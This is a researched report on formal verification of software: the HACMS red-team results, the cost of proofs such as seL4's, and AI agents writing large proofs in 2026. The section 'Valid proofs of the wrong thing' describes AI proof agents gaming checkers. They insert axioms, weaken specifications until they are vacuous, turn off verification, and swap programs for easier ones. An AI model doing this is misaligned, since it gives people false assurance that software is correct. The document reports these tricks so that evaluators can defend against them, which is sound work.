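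An early version of the quadcopter's communication software was vulnerable to a replay attack, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. The copy is well formed and carries valid authentication, so the aircraft can accept it even while rejecting every malformed or unauthenticated message. Preventing this takes a further requirement, such as a number in each message that the aircraft will accept only once. One of the red team's analysts found the attack by hand, and Draper's own verification tools then found it too.

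#### Misused tools

Draper's third finding was that engineers who used the tools but were not experts could not always tell what a tool had proved, so they might believe a system was more secure than it was. The seL4 kernel is a plausible example. It enforces whatever permissions its users set up, and a system like the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and permissions. A single wrong setting could connect two partitions that should be separate, and the kernel would still meet its specification. The air team generated these settings automatically to avoid such mistakes.

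This finding qualifies one of the program's best results, which is that Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. That result suggests people can build on verified components without being able to write the proofs themselves, but it seems they can also misunderstand what those proofs cover.

### How both statements can be true

DARPA and Draper assessed different things. DARPA's case study covers whether attackers took over an aircraft or escaped from a partition. In the tests it reports, they did neither. Draper listed every weakness it found in any of the vehicles, including some the organisers had ruled out of scope. A helicopter's software can confine an attacker to the camera partition even if the radio link has critical vulnerabilities.

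Some of the program's other claims are harder to defend. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft, but Draper found critical communications vulnerabilities in the newly built vehicles and a geofence violation on an air vehicle. Both accounts can be right if the communications problems were all in ground vehicles, or if Cofer and colleagues left out attacks that their assumptions excluded, such as jamming and the theft of an operator's identity. The geofence violation would also have to be unexploitable. The paper quotes the red team's praise at length but mentions none of the remaining weaknesses.

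Some public statements claimed more than the evidence supported. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Cofer as saying that the team had proofs that its systems contain no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it should not, "implies someone cannot hack it". That would be true only if the specification listed everything the software should not do and every assumption in the proof were correct. Draper's findings show that neither condition held throughout HACMS. Cofer and colleagues' abstract, which calls the software provably secure against many classes of attack, is much closer to the evidence.

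### How much does a failed attack prove?

Suppose that every attempt to break into a system has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

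| Failed attempts (n) | Exact upper bound on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The red team assessed the rebuilt aircraft after each of the three phases. If each assessment counts as one attempt, the red team's failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. Counting the two aircraft separately would give at most six attempts, which would still allow a success rate as high as 39%. Even 300 failures would be consistent with a success rate of 1%. That rate matters for a system that many people want to attack, because another 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one break-in.

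The HACMS attempts were not independent either. The same organisations attacked each time, with much the same skills and blind spots. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team took part in design meetings. The attackers therefore knew the vehicles very well, but they may also have come to share some of the designers' assumptions. The system also changed between attempts, because the researchers repaired what the red team had found.

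To see why independence matters, suppose half of all expert teams could always break into a system and the other half never could. The probability that ten teams chosen at random would all fail is 1 in 1,024. The probability that one team would fail ten times is 1 in 2, the same as for a single failure, so the last nine failures would add no information. Real teams do learn between attempts, so the truth for HACMS is somewhere between these extremes. DEF CON probably added some independent attempts, but nobody can calculate a bound from it without knowing how many participants were serious.

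HACMS is better evidence than this arithmetic alone suggests. The red team had broken into the original helicopter within an hour, so the team's later failures were not due to incompetence. The results also matched what seL4's isolation proof implies, since attackers with full control of the camera partition destroyed what was inside it but got no further. This kind of test mainly checks the proof's assumptions, such as how the hardware behaves and how the engineers configured the kernel. If those assumptions hold, the proof covers every possible input, so a few hard tests of them can provide more evidence than many random attacks.

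The tests cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers also divided the software into partitions, added encryption and authentication, and replaced old C code with code written in a safer language. The original quadcopter had no security, and ordinary encryption would have stopped some of the attacks on it. To isolate the effect of the proofs, DARPA would have needed the red team to also attack vehicles built by a second team with the same budget but no formal methods. The closest substitute is Draper's comparison with hardened systems in service, which is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

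### One jump is not a growth rate

The time needed to break into the helicopter rose from less than an hour to more than six weeks, an increase of at least 240 times at 40 working hours a week. Converting this into an annual growth rate would be meaningless, because the tests compared one old design with one new design. If engineers rebuilt another vehicle by the same methods a year later, they might get a similar improvement over its old software, but not a further 240-fold gain on top of the first.

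The later phases do not help measure a trend, because the red team's successes had already fallen to zero and could fall no further. The team's task also changed between phases, from attacking by radio, to attacking from inside the camera partition, to using an infected USB stick. Measuring a trend would take something more like the museum of old SAT solvers. Similar red teams would attack vehicles from different years, each built for the same cost, and record how many hours they needed to break in. DARPA has funded successor programs, but they would show a trend only if someone ran this kind of comparison.

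HACMS does provide one useful interval. seL4's developers published their proof of the kernel's correctness in 2009, and the helicopter withstood the in-flight attack in February 2017. Getting from a finished proof of one central component to a demonstration on a full-sized aircraft took more than seven years, and DARPA funded the work for much of that time.

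## What does a proof about software cost, and is the cost falling?

seL4, the kernel that confined the attackers in HACMS, is also the best-documented case of what a proof costs. Records for later systems are thinner. They suggest that proofs about small, carefully designed programs now cost several times less per line than seL4's did, but they say little about large programs.

Proof effort has five parts: writing the specification, designing the program so that a proof is feasible, finding the proof, integrating the verified program into a working product, and repairing the proof after changes. A tool that only finds proofs faster doesn't reduce the work in the other four parts, so forecasters need to know how much effort those take.

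### Where the effort on seL4 went

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein et al. (2014) put the kernel and its correctness proof at 22.7 person-years:

- *Designing and writing the kernel:* 2.2 person-years
- *Writing the specifications:* about 0.5
- *Building proof tools and libraries:* 9
- *Finding the proof:* 11

These are rough estimates, since the team began counting hours carefully only for later work.

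Designing the kernel for proof cost little. The developers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language that is easy to reason about mathematically, and then translated it into C by hand. A standard cost-estimation formula predicts 4 person-years for a kernel of this size, so writing the prototype first may even have saved money.

The 11 person-years of proof went mostly into invariants, the conditions that must hold before and after every operation. Klein et al. (2009), the original paper on the proof, reports more than 150 of them. One requires that if a program holds permission to reply to another, the other must be waiting for a reply. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages, which lasted 8 person-years. That stage also led to about 500 changes in the specification and design, roughly half of which fixed bugs. The proof effort therefore included finding many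 errors in the kernel as well as working out why it was correct.

People usually quote Kleppmann's figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for seL4. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog microkerneldude, argues that these figures include reusable tools and machine-generated proofs. People wrote about 165,000 of the lines, and the work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Each line of code therefore took a little over a quarter of a person-day to verify, rather than half a day.

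Later proofs about the same kernel took much less work. The team needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs cannot change data without permission, because it could reason about the short specification instead of the C code. It estimates that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times as long. Proving that programs cannot read each other's secrets took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into changing the specification and repairing older proofs to match.

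#### The price per line

Klein et al. put the cost at $362 per line of code for the whole 22.7 person-years. They expected that a team repeating the work on a new kernel, with the tools already built, would need 8 person-years, or $127 per line. Both figures imply about $139,000 per person-year. Heiser (2009) had put the project at $6 million for 25 person-years, or $240,000 per person-year. The estimated cost per line of seL4 therefore varies more than fivefold, depending on which labour rate is used and whether the work of building the tools is included.

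A typing error made verifying seL4 look far cheaper, relative to conventional certification, than it was. The 2009 paper gave $10,000 per line as the industry's rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of an international security standard. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million, about 14 times Heiser's figure. The 2014 paper corrected the rule of thumb to $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million, about one and a half times Heiser's figure. The saving from verification is therefore modest, though conventional certification would still give less assurance.

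#### Repairs

The cost of keeping a proof valid depends less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it disturbs. The seL4 team's examples cover a wide range:

| Change | Time to write it | Time to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
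| New kind of permission for replies | not stated | about 1 person-year |

The last change modified less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

A proof can also need maintenance even when the program has hardly changed. CompCert, the verified C compiler, was first released publicly in 2008, and its developers are still adapting it to new versions of the Rocq prover. However, Klein et al. point out that verification eliminates one common kind of change, fixing bugs in the implementation.

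### Are later systems cheaper?

Several later projects have published figures that allow a rough comparison with seL4.

The CompCert compiler had taken 50,000 lines of proof and 4 person-years by 2011, according to Leroy's talk that year, *Verifying a compiler*. *A Strange Attractor* gives 6 person-years, perhaps because the compiler kept growing. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes BilbyFs, a file system written in Cogent. Cogent's compiler automatically proves that its C output matches the source program, so people can reason about the simpler source. *Verus* (2024) reports on a set of systems verified with the Verus tool, which builds on Rust. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small kernel verified with Verus.

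| System | Date of report | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years on proof | Person-years per 1,000 lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2009 | 8,700 | 165,000 | 11 (20 with tools) | 1.3 (2.3 with tools) |
| CompCert | 2011 | in the next column | 50,000, with the compiler | 4 | – |
| BilbyFs (two operations) | 2017 | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| Verus systems | 2024 | 6,100 | 31,000 | – | – |
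| Atmosphere | 2025 | 6,000 | about 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Atmosphere's proof took a fifth as much effort per line as seL4's. If the effort fell steadily over the 16 years between the two papers, it would have halved about every seven years. That rate is a weak basis for a forecast because it comes from only two kernels, which differ in much more than their dates.

One difference is what the teams proved. When the specification of a sorting program becomes more complete, the proof grows even if the code stays the same. seL4 has an unusually demanding specification. Heiser writes that every supposedly similar but simpler kernel he has seen gave up either generality or performance. He helped create seL4 and wrote this before the Atmosphere paper appeared, so his remark is neither independent nor about Atmosphere, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons per line. The BilbyFs figure is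 also hard to compare, because it covers two operations of an unfinished proof.

Skill and timing matter too. The seL4 team had to build its tools as it went. Chen and colleagues already had Verus, designed their kernel and its proof together, and could draw on the experience of earlier projects. Nobody has run a same-conditions comparison by giving a 2009 team and a 2025 team the same program and specification.

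Heiser's own data allow a slightly fairer test. He argues that proof length should grow with the square of specification length, so the useful quantity is

lines of proof / (lines of specification)²

With both lengths in thousands of lines, this comes to 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, whose developers also wrote their proofs interactively. It is 2.7 for Ironclad, which uses the solver-based tool Dafny, and 2.1 for an unnamed system verified with Verus. Solver-based tools seem to need about a third as much proof text. But Ironclad is older than Verus, and the Verus system's figure is only slightly lower, which suggests that much of the reduction came from the single change from interactive to solver-based proof and that improvement since then has been slow. The evidence is weak because two other systems in Heiser's data fit neither group.

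A cheaper project may also use a weaker method than full proof. *Converos* reports that four person-months of work on 12 concurrent kernel modules uncovered 20 bugs. The work combined model checking, which explores the behaviour of a model, with checks that the code conforms to the model. For many companies that would be better value than a full proof, but listing it in the table above would wrongly suggest that full proofs have become cheaper.

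### Can anyone predict the length of a proof?

The square law that A Strange Attractor uses comes from three studies by the group behind seL4. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) found that specifications lengthen in proportion to code. Staples et al. (2014) examined nine projects connected with the kernel and found that effort, in person-weeks, rises in proportion to lines of proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a large proof. The length of a lemma's proof grew with the square of the size of its statement.

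Combined, these results imply that effort grows with the square of code size. Klein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each step. The three studies measured different things, and the square relation is between a lemma and its proof, not a whole system and its proof. The relation is also much weaker if one counts the parts of a statement that its proof never uses, and an engineer planning a project can only guess which parts those will be. When other researchers checked about 200 collections of proofs, the relation held well in only about 50, although proofs about software fitted best. Even where it held, the constants differed so much between projects that one project's figures could not predict the effort another would need.

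If the square law does hold, it gives engineers a strong reason to divide programs into parts. Suppose that verifying a system with a specification of size S costs cS², where c is a constant. Dividing it into m independent modules of equal size gives a total cost of

m × c(S/m)² = cS²/m

At seL4's original level of effort, verifying ten separate modules of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years, compared with 2,000 for a single program of 100,000 lines. Proving that the modules work together would take additional effort, which could be large. Heiser doubts that seL4 itself could be divided at all, because almost everything in a kernel of its type is connected to everything else.

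A Strange Attractor takes 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of the effort that went into the Linux kernel, as the upper limit for a major project. It estimates that this much effort could verify about 100,000 lines of code without AI, or about a million if AI makes the proof work 100 times faster. These figures would fit tightly connected programs better, since programs that divide cleanly could be much larger and still be feasible to verify.

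Simple productivity rates don't do much better. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Shankar takes a rate of three to four weeks per 1,000 lines of proof from the seL4 project. At that rate, 165,000 lines would take 10 to 14 person-years, close to the team's reported 11. Shankar then assumes five to ten lines of proof per line of code, which gives 1,500 to 3,000 verified lines of code per person-year. seL4's developers managed about 800 and Atmosphere's about 4,000. Shankar trusts the underlying figures only to within a factor of ten, and a range that wide would hide any plausible improvement since 2009.

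### How much would cheaper proof search save?

Suppose a project's total cost is 1 and the share spent on finding proofs is p. Everything else then costs 1 − p. If proof search becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new total is (1 − p) + p/k, so the cost falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If proof makes up 80% of the cost (p = 0.8) and becomes 100 times cheaper (k = 100), the new cost is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original, a reduction by a factor of about 4.8. If proofs were free, the factor would be 5.

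seL4 is a reasonable source for the 0.8. Leaving out the tools, finding the proof took 11 of 13.7 person-years. If a project has to build its tools as well, and AI doesn't help with that, the share drops to 11 of 22.7, or 0.48.

| Share spent on proof search (p) | Search 10 times cheaper | Search 100 times cheaper | Search free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.48 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
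| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

Once the speed-up k is above about ten, it matters less than p, the share of a project that AI-written proofs replace. A forecaster who knows exactly how far the cost of AI-written proofs will fall, but doesn't know p, could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

#### Amazon's experience

The 0.33 in the table comes from *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*, which describes AuthV2, the engine that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud services. Engineers spent four years developing it, and it had to behave exactly like the engine it replaced. A third of the effort went to specification, proofs and implementation, a third to compilation, and a third to testing and validation. Proof search was part of the first third, so p was at most 0.33. Even if the proofs had taken no effort, the project would still have needed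 at least two-thirds of the work.

AuthV2 is probably a better guide than seL4 to the cost of replacing software that a company already depends on. The new engine went live in early 2024 and makes decisions three times faster than the old one, and Amazon's engineers say they have since changed it quickly and with confidence. For a company that runs a program constantly, such gains could outweigh the cost of the proof.

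Amazon has also verified software at a scale close to seL4's. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs for the component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart, which engineers designed for verification from the start. At Shankar's rate, that many lines would take roughly 16 to 22 person-years, although the rate comes from a different team and may not apply.

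Large verification projects still take a lot of work, even in industry. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use. The largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code, yet took teams of specialists several person-years.

#### Why larger programs could gain more

The share p may change as programs grow. If proof search follows the square law while specification and design grow in proportion to size, a system ten times as large as seL4 would need 1,100 person-years of search instead of 11, and 27 person-years of specification and design instead of 2.7. Search would then be 98% of the total effort, and reducing it 100-fold would cut the total about 30-fold, from 1,127 person-years to 38.

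This is the most optimistic reading of the formula, and it depends on a poorly supported square law. It also leaves out integration and repair, which limited the possible savings most at Amazon and on seL4's larger changes. If that work also grows faster than program size, the gain would be much smaller.

### What DARPA's later programs are trying to measure

The public record of HACMS covers the attacks in far more detail than the costs. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reviews HACMS and its successors for the US Army but doesn't give a price for any of them. It reports a DARPA estimate that formal methods, applied broadly, could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. A program manager would also need to know the cost to decide whether to start using them.

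The successors mostly address work that faster proof search would not reduce. Assured Micropatching develops tools for repairing embedded software whose source code no longer exists. The Army tried formal methods on a light vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, under this program. Mills and colleagues report that a red team that got into the system still could not make the vehicle do anything its operator had not approved.

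DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems* (PROVERS) describes tools that reduce the work of repairing proofs and guide ordinary engineers towards designs that are easy to verify. Defence Leaders, a trade publication, reports that BAE Systems received $6 million for its part. Dividing that sum by lines of verified code wouldn't give a meaningful cost per line, because the contract is one of several and pays for research on tools.

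Another PROVERS team, led by Collins Aerospace, has shown how to avoid some of the proof work. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports running its existing drone-mission software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. The combined system completed a surveillance mission with several drones in a simulation with real hardware. The team reused the kernel's proof and needed no new proof about the mission software, but it gained no assurance that the mission software is correct.

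Collins Aerospace (2026) described using language models to write specifications for parsers. People can inspect a specification more easily than code. This approach could reduce the cost of writing specifications as well as proofs, provided that the inspectors notice what is missing. Cofer (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems*, still sees barriers to adoption among defence and aerospace companies, even though large technology companies now use formal methods at scale.

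The Resilient Software Systems Capstone is the best prospect for real cost data. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says the Capstone's projects will apply the tools to military systems already in use, and will assess the resilience gained and the cost, time and expertise required. Each project lasts about 24 months. The first is on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, and DARPA is planning others with the Army, the Navy and NASA. Testing after a typical software upgrade to an older weapon system can take 12 to 18 months, which provides a useful baseline for time. DARPA announced the Reaper project in June 2025, so full results are unlikely before mid-2027.

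GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a related effort, the Accelerator, in which a red team attacks a system before and after engineers apply the tools. Unlike HACMS, the Accelerator could link a measured gain in security to a measured cost, but neither program would show how much of the gain came from the proofs.

DARPA does not yet seem to know how much assurance is worth buying. In May 2026 it asked outsiders for ways to match levels of resilience to a mission's needs and budget, according to *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026).

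## How much have AI systems that write proofs changed the trend?

Before 2026, specialists wrote almost every large proof about software. That year, AI agents wrote proofs about an operating-system kernel, the encryption in the Signal messaging app and 123 open-source libraries. Some of these proofs are many times longer than the proof for the seL4 kernel. On a rough comparison, the price of writing a proof fell further in about a year than in the previous sixteen, but people still have to decide what to prove.

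### How an unreliable model can produce a reliable proof

An AI system writes a proof by trying, failing and trying again. For example, it might try to prove the claim from binary search that if 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M, then lo + (hi − lo)/2 is at most M.

1. The model reads the claim and writes a proof in the language of Lean or another prover.
2. The proof checker works through it. If the model forgot to use the fact that lo ≤ hi, the checker stops at the step that needs it and returns an error.
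3. The model reads the error, repairs the proof and submits it again.
4. The loop ends when the checker accepts the whole proof or the budget runs out.

The model can be wrong most of the time. If each attempt independently has probability q of being valid, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and n = 60, the chance of at least one valid proof is about 95%. Without a checker, someone would have to find the three or so valid proofs among the 60. For this reason, Kleppmann considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models.

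Real attempts are not independent, and a model may fail at some problems however often it tries. Fiducia, a programming-language project, describes a Rocq proof that Claude worked on for four days, at a cost of about $3,000. After more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, five lemmas remained unproved. If each round had an independent 0.1% chance of proving a given lemma, Claude would have had a 95% chance of proving it within 3,000 rounds. An expert can sometimes get such a project working again by changing the plan. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an earlier account, found that Claude could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert as project manager.

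### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

More attempts also make an agent more likely to find a loophole. If one bad attempt in a thousand gets through a gap in the rules, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 such attempts will. A checker confirms only that a proof leads from its assumptions to its stated conclusion, so an agent can cheat by tampering with the assumptions, the conclusion, or the program that the conclusion describes.

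An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. An agent stuck on the midpoint claim could declare the claim an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This trick is easy to catch because Lean can list the axioms behind any proof. Ordinary proofs need at most three standard axioms, but the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits built had a fourth in its list. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on failures in AI-written verified code, cites several ways to bypass verification from Dafny's manual, including a setting that turns it off for a piece of code.

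Honest projects make unproved assumptions too. The Ethereum Foundation audited a Lean verification of SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The project's announcement listed, among other assumptions, that certain lookup tables were correct and that memory behaved consistently. These assumptions may well be reasonable, but a user who hears only that SP1 is "verified" would not know about them.

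An agent can also weaken the specification. If it changes the precondition of the midpoint claim to "lo < hi and hi < lo", no pair of numbers qualifies, and the checker will accept a proof of any claim about the midpoint. *Maestro* (2026) describes a team of cooperating agents. To guard against this, the agent that writes the program can edit only marked regions of the file, which exclude the specification and the theorem.

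Some specifications are too weak from the start. The zlib theorem, which de Moura (2026) prints in full in *Lean*, states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The real program also passed zlib's test suite, which presumably rules this out.

A mistake that makes a statement too strong usually comes to light because nobody can prove the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to AI-written Lean code from a blog on formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but can never be proved, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement too weak tends to go unnoticed, because the proof arrives sooner and is taken as a success.

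Changing the program is the subtlest of these tricks, because the agent may have broken no rule. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software repositories, has a mode that lets agents choose the program they verify. One task's reference program was the Hungarian algorithm, an efficient way to assign workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Agents replaced its 409 lines with 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. The replacement is correct and much easier to verify, but the specification didn't cover running time. With 20 workers there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible assignments, so at a billion a second the program would need 77 years. The Hungarian algorithm takes on the order of 20³, or 8,000, steps.

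Evaluators have responded with extra checks. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the proof passes five checks. Three are mechanical, including one for new axioms, and two look for proofs that pass the mechanical checks without being genuine. The last two require judgement, which brings back some of the uncertainty the proof checker was supposed to remove.

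### What the benchmark scores show

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write both a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. In September 2025, the models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, and GPT-5 did best in Verus and Lean. These percentages seem to include every task that at least one model solved, so a single model would have scored lower.

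The gap between the three tools exists partly because Verus programs use fixed-size machine integers, so the model must prove that they don't overflow, and because models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. The problems also differed between tools, a difference that *AlgoVeri* (2026) removes by using the same classical algorithms in all three.

The vericoding paper reports that success rates on DafnyBench, which tests the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. DafnyBench can therefore show little further progress. Researchers have since built harder sets. According to *P³* (2026), Verina requires the specification as well as the program and the proof, and the paper's own set, Lean4Commit0, uses real libraries from GitHub. VeriContest draws on programming competitions. None of the newer sets, including VeriBench and VeriSoftBench,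 seems to have a series of scores in which only the model changes.

Other tests come closer to working software. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* used curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library in production use. Some of its functions take an expert days to verify. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) used theorems from seL4's proof. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, models translated a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved that each translation was faithful. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) tested an agent, AoA, on NTP4VC-Pearl, a set of logical statements that remain to be proved after a tool processes a program and its specification.

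| Published | Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Vericoding in Lean | GPT-5 and others | 26.8% |
| – | curve25519-dalek in Lean | GPT-5-mini | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| March 2026 | seL4 theorems | purpose-built search system | 36.2%, by lines of proof |
| – | Textbook translation | several leading models | 97% of 1,276 |
| July 2026 | NTP4VC-Pearl | AoA | 89.2% |
| August 2026 | *Vero*, linked-list task | Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 of 109 (74%) |

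The tasks and budgets in these rows differ, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the rows shouldn't be treated as a trend. Cryptography provides better evidence of change. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (August 2026), an agent wrote a complete set of proofs for a library that people had already verified, under the same specifications and without hints. It covered all 813 of the human lemmas that the paper compares. That is a large improvement on 17 of 65, even allowing for a stronger model and a different prover.

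The seL4 test also simulated an engineer working with an AI system. The system received the opening lines of each human proof and tried to finish it, which reduced the number of lines a human had to write by 71.1% on average. An engineer would save less in practice, because the simulation always supplied correct opening lines, and much of an engineer's time goes into finding out which opening will succeed.

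#### Leaked answers and private tests

seL4's proof has been public for years, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues that public tests soon measure recall rather than reasoning, and that future ones should keep their tasks, specifications and proofs hidden. An agent can also find answers during the test. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) deals with agents that can search files, run commands and use the network. It isolates each agent while it works, then checks the finished proof afresh. It also shows that infrastructure errors can invalidate a total score.

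Galois has a stake in this argument because it is building two verification benchmarks of its own, but the argument is a good one. The drawback of hidden tests is that outsiders cannot inspect the specifications. Feng and colleagues found that about 10% of the specifications were faulty in the two public sets they examined. If a private set had as many, nobody outside would know, and a difference between scores of 89% and 97% might mean very little.

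The large software projects of 2026 are better evidence of AI systems' ability to write proofs than the benchmarks are. Their proofs were new, which avoids most of the problem of leaked answers.

### The largest proofs about real software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes the largest AI proof effort by volume, covering 123 libraries that already had fuzz tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the compiled program fail. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

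Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved much richer properties of Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs, written by agents, are about machine code, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small test program linked to Signal's library, for conversations between two people, and leaves out key generation. The team also put two old bugs back into test programs and proved that each one violated a security theorem. This helps guard against specifications so weak that broken software would also satisfy them.

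The most important result for operating systems is a theorem in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) about xv6, a small kernel used for teaching. The theorem covers a machine with eight processor cores and holds for every order in which the cores, devices, interrupts and power failures can act. As recently as July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that tests of machine-learning provers left out concurrency and shared memory almost entirely. Concurrency has also held up a proof of multicore seL4. The xv6 result suggests that this obstacle may be getting easier to overcome, although xv6 is far simpler than a kernel built for speed.

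Three smaller projects help with costs and human effort. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) verified standard algorithms such as SHA-3. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) proved one stage of a compiler correct. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) worked on part of a widely used decompression library and found undefined behaviour in it.

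| Project | Lines of proof | Time or price | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | about 180 million | – | had already written the fuzz tests |
| Signal | about 6.5 million | four weeks | guided the specifications; reviewed the 1% of code that agents flagged |
| xv6 | – | under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus servers | wrote 6,058 prompts |
| Cryptographic Rust | 125,000 | a few dollars per line of code | wrote detailed instructions and proof automation |
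| Compiler stage | 7,783 | about 96 hours | guided and reviewed, but wrote no proofs |
| liblzma decoder | – | 1,595 agent sessions | approved every model and specification |

Proof length is a poor measure of achievement here. People had already proved a comparable compiler stage correct in 5,294 lines over several months, so the AI version is about one and a half times as long. The AI system also followed a proof strategy that the human experts had invented.

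The xv6 price is far below the millions of dollars that seL4 cost, but it excludes the researchers' time. Most of their prompts were short requests to finish a particular proof, while others settled which abstraction to use. If reading the agents' work and writing a prompt took five minutes on average, the 6,058 prompts would take about 500 hours. At seL4's labour rate of $139,000 a year, that time would cost about $34,000, more than ten times the subscriptions. The total would still be a small fraction of what earlier kernels cost.

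Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar division of labour, in which experts guided AI models in producing a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the kind of processor in most PCs and servers. The security company Zellic believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

### What mathematics adds

Mathematics gives an independent test of how long a proof AI systems can write. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents proved about 30,300 theorems and wrote 13 million lines, nearly 80 times as many as people wrote for seL4. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers confirmed it.

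The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the run's six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at a comparable model's list price. It also describes a failed first attempt, in which the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. The second attempt succeeded, which is relevant evidence about large software proofs because they need the same kind of coordination.

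Other results followed quickly. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports 3.2 million lines of Lean for about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and servers. Three engineers coordinated the agents, and mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and the key intermediate statements. These projects formalized published proofs, but in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had taken him and Claude about 41 days. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the checkable version has 17 million lines and that the maintainers of the checking tool certified it the next day.

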